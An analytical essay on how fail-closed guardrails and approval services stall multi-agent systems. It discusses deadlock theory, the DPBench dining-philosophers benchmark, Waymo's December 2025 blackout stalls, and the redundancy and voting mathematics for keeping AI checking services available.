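A stall ends when the guardrail comes back, but a retry storm is harder to end because the restored guardrail may be working at full speed on requests that no worker is still waiting for. In a deadlock, the queue may be empty and every service may be running, but each worker is waiting for another blocked worker.

*System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, sets out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock. Suppose one purchasing worker is placing an order with a supplier and has locked the supplier's record. It next needs the department's budget record. A second worker, which is cancelling another order with the same supplier, has locked the budget record and next needs the supplier's record.

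1. Exclusive use: only one worker at a time can lock a record.
2. Holding while waiting: each worker keeps its first record while it waits for the other.
3. No forced release: nothing in the system takes a record away from the worker that holds it.
4. Circular waiting: the first worker waits for the second, and the second waits for the first.

Neither worker can proceed, and any other worker that needs either record will have to wait too. The company can prevent the deadlock by removing any one of the four conditions.

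A guardrail outage makes such collisions more likely because workers hold their locks for longer. If the first worker normally holds the supplier's record for two seconds, the second will rarely need it during that time. A ten-minute outage gives the second worker plenty of time to lock the budget record and start waiting for the supplier's. When the guardrail returns and approves the order, the first worker tries to lock the budget record. Each worker now holds the record the other needs, so they remain deadlocked even though the outage is over.

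Task slots can cause the same problem. Suppose all forty workers ask the coordinator for a helper at once. Each worker keeps its own slot while it waits for another slot for its helper, so no slot becomes free. Google describes a similar deadlock between servers that each use one pool of threads both to answer requests and to wait for each other's answers.

To find deadlocks in a running system, engineers can draw an arrow from each resource a worker holds to each resource it is waiting for. When there is only one of each resource, such as a particular supplier's record, a closed loop means a deadlock, given the other three conditions. When there are several identical copies, as with task slots, Coffman and colleagues point out that a loop shows only that a deadlock is possible. A worker outside the loop may finish and free a slot.

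### When the repair needs the broken service

Fail-closed rules can cause a deadlock even when no component holds a lock. Suppose the company has a repair agent that restarts failed services. Restarting a service is a tool call, so it needs the guardrail's approval. If the guardrail crashes, the repair agent notices within seconds and proposes the right command, but the guardrail has to be running to approve its own restart. The halt could last indefinitely, even though every component is obeying its rules.

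Circular dependencies can also be longer and harder to see. If the audit log runs out of disk space, an agent might be able to free some by deleting old files, but the deletion needs a confirmed record in the audit log, which has no room for one. If a misplaced comma in the shared configuration file disables the policy engine, correcting the file may require the policy engine's approval.

Some circular dependencies appear only when every service restarts at once. Suppose the identity service reads its rules from the policy engine, which needs a token from the identity service before it can answer requests. In normal operation, the policy engine always has a valid token, so nobody notices the dependency. After a power cut, neither service can start because each needs the other to be running already.

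The four conditions apply only loosely here. The guardrail is the only source of verdicts, and the repair agent may not proceed without one. But no worker holds a lock that the system could take away, and changing the order in which agents take locks would not help. The designer has to break the circular dependency by providing a way to make the repair that does not depend on the broken service. The repair agent might have permission in advance to run one fixed restart command, or an engineer might use an emergency override.

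A reviewer can find these circular dependencies by tracing what each repair in the dependency table needs, including the logins of the people doing the work. If a repair depends, directly or indirectly, on the broken component itself, the system can't repair that component by the normal route. Checking five services takes little time, and it is better to do it before an outage, while the engineers can still log in.

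### What DPBench tested

In 1965, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced the dining philosophers problem, now a standard illustration of deadlock. Philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, each waits for a fork that a neighbour is holding, and nobody eats.

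In February 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, used this problem to test language models. At each step, an agent sees the state of its two forks and chooses to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it holds or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats and puts them back. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. In simultaneous mode all agents choose at once, while in sequential mode they take turns and each sees the result of the previous move. The test covered five models and a baseline that picked legal actions at random. These are the deadlock rates for five agents with the default instructions and no messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

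| Agent | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

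In simultaneous mode, every model deadlocked more often than agents choosing at random, though the interval for GPT-5.2 overlaps with the random baseline's. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same move at the same moment, which leaves them waiting on each other in a circle, while random agents are less likely to move together.

The benchmark defines "deadlock" broadly. It counts one as soon as every fork is held and nobody can eat, even though an agent could still put its fork down. It also counts episodes that run out of time before all the agents have eaten enough, and most of Claude's failures in sequential mode were of this kind. In those episodes, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same mode, and the agents kept waiting for one another until the episode ended.

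Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash in simultaneous mode. With one round of messages before each move, the agents still deadlocked in 86.7% of episodes. With three rounds, the rate fell from 90% to 0% (20 episodes, interval 0.0–16.1%), and with five rounds it was 5%. About 76% of the time, the agents did what they had announced. Plausibly, one round lets the agents announce the same plan, while later rounds let some of them change it. Letting the agents remember earlier steps did not measurably help.

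Three rounds of discussion needed four to five times as many model calls per episode. Discussion also requires a working model, so if the model provider is down, the purchasing company's workers can't negotiate over locks or propose orders.

Raising the group from 5 to 10 agents cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%, and the random baseline's from 13.3% to 0%. According to *DPBench*, the rates fell because a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, and that is a smaller share of the possible arrangements at a larger table. One agent that hesitates or reaches the other way can let a neighbour eat, and there are more chances for that to happen with ten agents.

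Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test this explanation, and it probably covers only part of the effect. If ten agents behaved like two independent groups of five that both had to lock up, Gemini's rate would be about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), far above the observed 10%. The same rough calculation gives about 2% for random choice, which fits the observed 0%. The models may have behaved differently at the larger table because their instructions included the number of philosophers, which made the ten-agent prompt slightly different.

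The result is also a poor reason to add more workers. The number of forks grows with the number of philosophers, but the purchasing company would still have only one budget record if it doubled its workforce to eighty.

DPBench tests competition for resources, not the loss of a checking service. None of its components fail, and its agents don't need approval to act. Its results are relevant to the lock conflicts that an outage can leave behind, but they don't measure how often a guardrail failure would stop a real system.

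### Preventing deadlocks

The simplest change in the purchasing system is for workers to lock the supplier and budget records only after the guardrail has approved the order. During a guardrail outage, workers would then wait without holding records that others need. The budget may change between the approval and the order, so the worker has to check it again after locking the record. A comparison with the spending limit is enough, so this check does not need the guardrail.

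Fixed resource ordering prevents circular waiting by making every worker take locks in the same order, for instance supplier records before budget records. The worker cancelling an order then couldn't hold the budget record while waiting for the supplier's. In DPBench, a similar instruction told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, and Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 0%. However, a worker must know early on what it will need. If it holds the budget record and then discovers that it needs another supplier, it has to release the budget record and start again. The order must also cover every lock. Coffman and colleagues describe an IBM operating system that acquired storage, devices and data sets in a fixed order when it started a piece of work, but programs could still create a circular wait through another locking facility that didn't follow the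 order.

Enforcing the order in the software that grants the locks is safer than putting it in the agents' instructions. Gemini followed the rule in a game with only four possible moves, but Cursor's agents kept misusing locks despite repeated changes to their prompts.

Timeouts with forced release remove the third condition. If a worker holds a record for longer than a set limit, such as two minutes, the system takes it back and gives it to the next worker. This also frees locks held by crashed workers. But the system can't distinguish a crashed worker from one waiting for a slow verdict, so during an outage it may take locks from workers in the middle of an order. If one of them later receives its verdict and continues, two workers may change the same record. The database should therefore reject changes from a worker whose lock has expired. Coffman and colleagues recommend forced release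 only for resources whose state is easy to save and restore, which rules out a payment that has already gone to the bank.

Forced release can also lead to livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress. A University of Virginia course reading gives the example of agents that detect a deadlock, back off, try again and end up in the same deadlock. Forty workers with identical software and timeouts may be prone to this.

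Symmetry breaking avoids the repetition by making the agents behave differently. Each worker might wait for a random time before trying again, or the company might give workers different priorities. In DPBench, telling Gemini agents to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of grabbing immediately cut their deadlock rate to 0%, but the group ate only 0.275 meals per step, compared with 0.733 under the ordering rule. Random waiting makes collisions less likely but can't rule them out, and fixed priorities can leave the lowest-ranked worker waiting for as long as others keep arriving.

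If a deadlock still occurs, the system has to cancel at least one of the tasks in the circle. Coffman and colleagues describe a method that assigns a penalty to taking back each resource and searches for the set with the lowest total. For the purchasing workers, the penalty should depend on how far each order has gone. Cancelling a worker that has only looked up a price loses a few seconds of work, but the system should avoid cancelling one that has already paid a supplier.

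## Waymo's stalled cars in the December 2025 San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the affected area. The cars could cross a dark junction by themselves, but sometimes they first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic for a reply. Like the purchasing workers, the cars all depended on the same human approvers, although they were not language-model agents.

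Most of the public evidence comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi companies to charge fares. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city responded two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency departments. Waymo's managers answered questions at a public hearing of a city committee on 2 March.

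### How the queue formed

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes also send a confirmation request to the company's remote-assistance staff. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies, such staff generally don't steer but give guidance, approvals or clarifications when a car can't proceed or is unsure how to. A Waymo car that has requested confirmation waits for an answer, so remote assistance is a checking service and the car fails closed.

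The first lights failed at about noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

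The suspension didn't clear the streets immediately. SFMTA said reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident-response programme, told the March hearing that the company had let trips in progress continue so riders could reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered up to 64 according to SFMTA and at least 63 according to a figure that SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave after the hearing. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, and the 829 cars averaged nearly two stops each.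 Waymo reported in a 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. The city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car blocked its route. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At 5:32, dispatchers had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold about the car. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car blocking traffic at the burning substation. They had arrived at 2:20 p.m., long before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain that case.

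SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which ran 41 minutes late.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the hearing that Mayor Daniel Lurie also contacted the company himself and got through almost at once. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives said that the surge in requests that stalled the cars had also delayed answers on the emergency line.

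The city had the same problem during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called the line five times and spent 38 minutes on it without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Why the precaution failed at scale

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and the company believes they worked in smaller outages. On a normal day, one car may send a request about a delivery van while another, across the city, sends one about a closed lane. These requests are unrelated, so the total is predictable and a small staff can serve many cars.

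A larger fleet needs fewer remote workers per car, because random peaks in requests are smaller relative to the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that each car needs one minute of a remote worker's time every 80 minutes, at moments unrelated to the other cars' requests. A fleet of 80 cars then keeps one worker busy on average, and five workers, or one for every 16 cars, are enough more than 99.9% of the time. A fleet of 800 cars keeps ten busy on average, and 21 workers, or about one for every 38 cars, are enough just as often.

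Suppose the power fails, and a quarter of the cars in each fleet reach a dark junction and ask for confirmation within the same minute. The small fleet's five workers can answer its 20 requests in four minutes. The large fleet's 21 workers need almost ten minutes to answer 200, while ten times as many cars wait on the same streets. The large fleet's staffing was efficient when requests arrived independently, but it is too low when one event causes many at once.

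The blackout was one common cause. The software was probably another, since cars with the same software and the same threshold for requesting help will tend to request it at the same junctions. Human drivers vary in how cautious they are at a dark traffic light, and the bolder ones keep some traffic moving. This resembles Reid and colleagues' "monoculture collapse", except that the cars had low confidence in the same situations instead of making the same mistake.

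The waiting cars may also have added to the load. A car that stops at a junction slows the traffic behind it, which keeps other robotaxis in the blackout area longer and exposes them to more unusual situations. Waymo's records don't show how large this effect was.

### What the data leave open

The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more by a car that can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that an expert must review a stop by hand to be certain the car needed the help it received. Not all the stops happened at dark lights, and some cars may have been giving way, waiting behind another stationary vehicle, or caught in congestion from the blackout. The retrievals include cars parked out of the flow of traffic. The 1,593 stops are therefore not a count of cars that blocked a junction while waiting for a person.

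The same figure can also understate the disruption. A car that held up a junction for 110 seconds isn't counted, and a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations. It also gave no figure for an ordinary Saturday, so the number of extra stops the blackout caused is unknown.

At a commission conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later, but at the March hearing its representatives still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

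SFMTA warned that the city's count of 42 incidents is an undercount because its staff had put emergency work ahead of paperwork. First responders recorded that they had moved stalled cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo was aware of only two.

The filing says only that response times for remote assistance were "longer than typical". Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reported in March 2026 that, according to the company, about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars in six US cities. That is about 43 cars per worker, but the figure is not specific to the night of the blackout. Waymo declined to give the hearing its ratio of remote staff to cars. None of the seven companies in the Markey report would disclose how often their cars request remote assistance.

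If about 70 people were on duty that night, average demand alone would not explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation, there would have been about 11 requests a minute between noon and 11 p.m., and staff could have spent more than six minutes on each. If half the crossings fell between 5 and 6 p.m., however, staff would have had only about 70 seconds for each. The 7,000 also excludes cars that failed to cross, and the same staff had to serve other cities. A sharp peak is a plausible explanation for the backlog, but there are others.

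In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible explanations for the delays, which he labelled as speculation. The blackout might have disabled mobile networks, so that the cars couldn't reach the staff. The cars might have rejected the staff's advice. Or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly once they exceeded the staff's capacity, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention mobile coverage. If the cars had no connection, hiring more staff wouldn't have helped them.

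The distance to the remote staff is a less likely cause. Half of them work in the Philippines, and at the hearing Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on overseas staff in an emergency. Waymo's figures in the Markey report put the one-way delay for a message at 250 milliseconds for overseas staff and 150 for staff in the United States. The extra tenth of a second can't account for a wait of several minutes, though it can matter when a car is moving.

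A human approver can also answer quickly but incorrectly. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to the same report. Waymo's cars can reject such advice, but this one did not. A company that pushes its approvers to clear a backlog faster may get more wrong answers.

### Cars that blocked other cars

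Pictures from the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Suppose three cars are lined up at an intersection where the traffic lights are out, and the third car asked for help first. If staff answer requests in the order they receive them, they clear the third car to go first, but it can't move because two cars are in front of it. The worker has spent time without freeing any road, and the third car may have to ask again by the time the first car moves.

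A fleet-wide system would prioritize the car whose movement frees the most other cars, or one that is blocking an ambulance. It would need the cars' relative positions, which a simple list of requests doesn't include. The purchasing company's approver has a similar problem if the oldest request comes from a worker that is waiting for another worker's lock.

Smith also questions whether the cars had a safe place to wait. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car is often designed to reach this condition, typically by pulling over, if it can't communicate with its remote staff in time. The report cites Waymo's letter on this point. A car standing in a junction or a traffic lane has stopped without reaching a safe state. Smith has long argued that the definition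 of the term should set a minimum standard. In his view, a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims.

### Waymo's changes and its defence

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that its managers can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to every car there. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

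Marking the whole region addresses the problem of many cars requesting help at once, because one decision about the blackout replaces hundreds of separate requests. It also concentrates the risk in that decision. If staff mark the wrong area, every car in it acts on the same false information, and if they mark it late, a queue of requests can still form in the meantime. The change also applies only to dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, burst water mains and closed bridges, and no single message would cover all of those.

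Waymo has given its emergency line operators more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Cooper said that a line to the city would now always be open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. He took responsibility for the communication failures and admitted that the company "did not perform well" in answering the city that evening. Waymo did not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

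Waymo argues that the blackout was exceptional and that its cars mostly coped. So many traffic lights had failed that there was gridlock across the city, and officials had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo told the commission that its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the "vast majority" of situations, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking. Another Waymo representative told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers.

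Even if that figure is right, it doesn't measure how often stopped cars block the road. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may crash very rarely and still block an ambulance.

### The critics and the regulators

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in handling many cars that needed help at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He argued in a Reuters analysis published in the Cyprus Mail that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

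Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want companies to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. This suits the problem of request surges better than a single permanent approval, because more cars may request help at once as a fleet grows.

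City officials objected mainly to having to do work that was Waymo's responsibility. Carroll said that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which could delay their response to life-threatening emergencies. In its filing, the city asked the state to require companies to scale their emergency plans to their fleets, discuss them with local agencies and test them in joint exercises. It also wants data on the number, duration and location of stops, and wants the commission to reject claims that this data is confidential.

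California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted rules in April 2026 for the companies that run them. Companies must respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. They must also be able to move their cars out of a designated emergency area within two minutes of an instruction, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, and the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company that doesn't correct violations.

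*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the rules took effect on 1 July and implement Assembly Bill 1777. That law dates from 2024, so the blackout can't have prompted it. The 53-minute call was more than 100 times as long as the new response limit. But the limit applies to calls from officials, not to how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request.

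A bill by State Senator Dave Cortese would address the queue of requests from cars more directly by limiting how many vehicles one remote worker can monitor. Having fewer cars per worker would clear a surge of requests faster but not prevent it. In the hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, one worker for every ten cars would clear the 200 requests in three minutes instead of ten.

California has also introduced penalties for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Such a penalty might have applied to the 40-minute ambulance delay.

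The California Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on the general question. In April 2026 it asked what further reporting and safety protocols driverless cars need once the DMV has approved them, according to a later commission document in a complaint against Waymo. In May, commission staff reviewing Waymo's application to expand asked for details of its procedures during operational disruptions and referred to the blackout, according to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026).

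San Diego's transit operator protested Waymo's expansion on the grounds that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as in San Francisco. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the protest was outside the scope of the review, and the DMV is responsible for the safe operation of cars on the road. Waymo described its incident teams, how it limits disruption and how it communicates with riders, and the commission's staff approved the expansion on 14 August.

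The DMV later restricted Waymo for a different reason, barring its cars from California's freeways because some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in November in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

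### What carries over to software agents

The purchasing company could have the same kind of surge. Suppose its human approver normally receives a dozen requests a day and spends five minutes on each. This takes an hour, so the approver seems to have plenty of time. Then a storm closes a port, and all forty workers ask to buy from suppliers that aren't on the approved list. Their requests take three hours and 20 minutes to answer, and other large purchases have to wait. The company couldn't have predicted this from its records of ordinary days, because on those days the requests were unrelated.

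The approver could save most of that time by answering the common question once, for instance by allowing three substitute suppliers until Friday. As with Waymo's regional marking, a mistake in that answer would affect all forty workers. The coordinator would also have to recognise that the forty requests are about the same port, which is hard if each worker describes the problem differently.

A car that asks for confirmation before it reaches a junction may still be able to pull over, but one already in the junction can't wait safely. An agent should likewise get its approvals before it starts a sequence it can't safely interrupt, such as paying a supplier and recording the payment. What the agent may do if it gets no answer is a separate decision.

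Approval rules from a pilot project also need recalculating as the number of agents grows. A rule that produces two requests an hour from five agents will produce 16 from 40, and far more in some hours if the agents use the same model and become unsure about the same things at once.

Other parts of the case apply less well to software agents. A stalled agent doesn't block a public street, although it may hold a lock that other agents need. Engineers can usually pause or restart all their agents from one place, whereas more than 60 of Waymo's stops required someone to retrieve the car in person. A delay that was dangerous at a junction may be harmless in an order queue. However, a car has to drive to the next junction before it sends a request about it, while a software agent can produce another request within seconds, so requests to its approver could surge much faster.

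Another difference is that Waymo's cars can reject the staff's suggestions, while a purchasing worker can't overrule its approver. As far as the public record shows, Waymo's remote assistance was overloaded but never stopped working, so the case is better evidence about slow approvers than about crashed guardrails.

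## Keeping checking services available

A crashed guardrail needs a working replacement, while an overloaded one needs more capacity or fewer requests. The purchasing company has to prepare for both, and it should start with the guardrail because it accounts for about 44 of the 62 hours a year when the workers can't act.

### A second guardrail

A replica is a second copy of a service. If the company runs two copies of its guardrail, it also needs a load balancer, a program that chooses which copy receives each order. Every few seconds, the load balancer sends each copy a test order for which the engineers know the right verdict. If a copy fails two tests in a row, the load balancer sends all orders to the other copy. The test has to require a real verdict, because a server can report that it is running while the model behind it is down.

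If each copy is unavailable 0.5% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. The pair's availability is therefore 99.9975%. With the other four checks unchanged:

0.9995 × 0.9999 × 0.9995 × 0.999975 × 0.999 ≈ 0.99788

The agents now lose about 19 hours a year instead of 62, and nearly all of that comes from the other four checks.

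The calculation assumes that no fault ever disables both guardrails, which is unrealistic. A fault that does so is a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each guardrail's downtime comes from faults that hit both, the pair's unavailability has two parts:

- shared faults: 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005
- separate faults that happen to overlap: (0.9 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.00002

Together they add up to 0.00052, or about 4.6 hours a year, and the whole chain's downtime rises to about 23 hours. The table gives the results for other shares.

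| Share of guardrail failures that hit both copies | Both guardrails down, hours a year | Whole chain down, hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 22.9 |
| 25% | 11.1 | 29.4 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 40.3 |
| All | 43.8 | 62.1 |

A third copy would prevent at most 11 minutes of downtime a year in the 10% case, because common faults would presumably disable it too. Halving the share of common faults to 5% would prevent more than two hours. The 10% is only an illustration. The company can estimate its own figure by counting the incidents that affected both copies, but a few years of records may contain only a handful.

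The load balancer can also fail to switch, and if this happens one time in twenty, it adds about two hours of downtime a year. Every order now passes through the load balancer as well, so if it is available only 99.9% of the time, its outages add nearly nine hours a year.

Running both copies all the time, with half the orders each, is better than leaving one idle, because an idle copy may have an expired key that nobody notices until it has to take over. Each copy must still be able to handle the full load. At 80 orders a minute, a guardrail that can check 100 a minute is enough. If the business grew to 120 orders a minute, each copy would check only 60 while both were running, but if one failed, the other would receive 20 more orders a minute than it could check.

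### A second model provider

If both guardrails call the same provider's model with the same account key, almost every failure affects both, and the company's situation is close to the bottom row of the table. If the second guardrail uses another provider's model, it can keep checking orders during an outage or a billing problem at the first provider. The workers also need to be able to switch providers, or the second guardrail will have no orders to check during an outage at the first.

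Running the same model in more places is a weaker protection. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records a fault that degraded OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in seven regions of Microsoft's cloud for about 20 hours on 9 and 10 March 2026. A company running the model in two of those regions could have had trouble with both copies.

Using two models from one provider may not help either. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter, in effect a guardrail, that serves all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported errors for an hour and 58 minutes, mainly in US regions and on its global endpoint, and listed seven affected models, from the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. Customers who ran their workers and their own guardrail on different Gemini models could have lost both.

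A second provider doesn't protect against faults in the company's own network or configuration, and the two providers may share infrastructure that neither discloses. The second provider's model may also approve orders that the first model would refuse, so the company should compare both on the same past orders before relying on either.

The load balancer should switch to the second guardrail only when the first doesn't respond, never when the first rejects an order. If each guardrail wrongly approves 5% of harmful orders and their errors are independent, retrying rejected orders on the second guardrail raises the share of harmful orders approved from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

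### Voting among three checkers

A company with three guardrails can have all of them check every order, but it then has to decide how many approvals an order needs. Suppose each guardrail is unavailable 1% of the time, wrongly approves 5% of harmful orders and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones, and that all these failures are independent.

If all three checkers must approve, the system works only when all three are available, which is 0.99³ = 97.03% of the time. A harmful order gets through only if all three wrongly approve it, so the rate is 0.05³ = 0.0125%.

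If two approvals are enough, one guardrail can be missing:

- availability: 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 99.97%
- harmful orders approved: 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.725%

If any one approval is enough, the system stops only when all three checking services are down, so its availability is 1 − 0.01³ = 99.9999%. But a harmful order gets through if any one service mistakenly approves it, which happens to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of harmful orders.

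| Approvals needed | Availability | Hours down a year | Harmful orders approved | Harmless orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.03% | 260 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 99.97% | 2.6 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Any one | 99.9999% | 0.01 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

One guardrail alone would be available 99% of the time and make mistakes on 5% of orders. Only the two-of-three rule improves on a single guardrail in every column. Requiring all three may still make sense for a few large payments that the company could never recover, where it can wait and have a person review the extra refusals.

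The error columns apply only when all three guardrails answer. About 2.9% of the time exactly one is missing, and the other two disagree on 9.5% of harmless orders. Roughly 0.28% of harmless orders therefore have no majority until the third guardrail returns, which is nine times the share implied by the availability figure alone.

The larger problem is that three guardrails built on one model don't fail independently. They have the same gaps in their training and tend to misread the same documents, so a forged invoice that imitates a trusted supplier's format well enough to fool one will probably fool the others. If all three always made the same mistakes, every voting rule would approve 5% of harmful orders. All three also stop working when the provider has an outage.

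### The Six Sigma Agent's claims

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a strong case for voting. Their system splits a job into small actions and gives each action to five AI agents. It groups similar answers, picks the largest group, and calls in more agents, up to 13, when the vote is close. They claim that if each agent is wrong 5% of the time, voting among five agents lowers the error rate to 0.11%, and using up to 13 lowers it to 3.4 errors per million actions. The second figure is the "Six Sigma" target from manufacturing, and would make the system 14,700 times as reliable as one agent.

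These figures assume independent errors, but Patel and colleagues also report how strongly the errors are correlated, on a scale where 0 is independent and 1 means that the agents always err together. They give about 0.4 for agents built on one model and about 0.08 for a mix of model families. Their formula for the error rate of a correlated group is:

(1 − correlation) × independent error rate + correlation × one agent's error rate

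With 13 agents from mixed families, the second term is 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than 1,000 times the claimed rate, and adding agents can't reduce it. With a single model, the second term is 2%.

They nevertheless conclude that a group of 11 could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake. By their own formula, 11 agents miss the target even when fully independent, and 13 could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

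The same formula changes the results for the three guardrails:

| Harmful orders approved | Independent | Mixed families (0.08) | One model (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.0125% | 0.41% | 2.0% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.725% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Requiring all three approvals looked 58 times as safe as requiring two. When all three agents run on the same model, it is only slightly safer and still has 260 hours of downtime a year. These figures may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that a shared mistake always affects every agent. If pairs of agents share mistakes instead, the two-of-three rule could approve up to 1.9% of harmful orders at a correlation of 0.08.

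The evidence for the headline rate of 3.4 errors per million is weak. The paper does not report the number of test actions, and an appendix derives the error rates from the formula for independent errors. That formula gives about one error per million for 13 agents, not 3.4. Showing by experiment that the rate is below 3.4 per million would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error.

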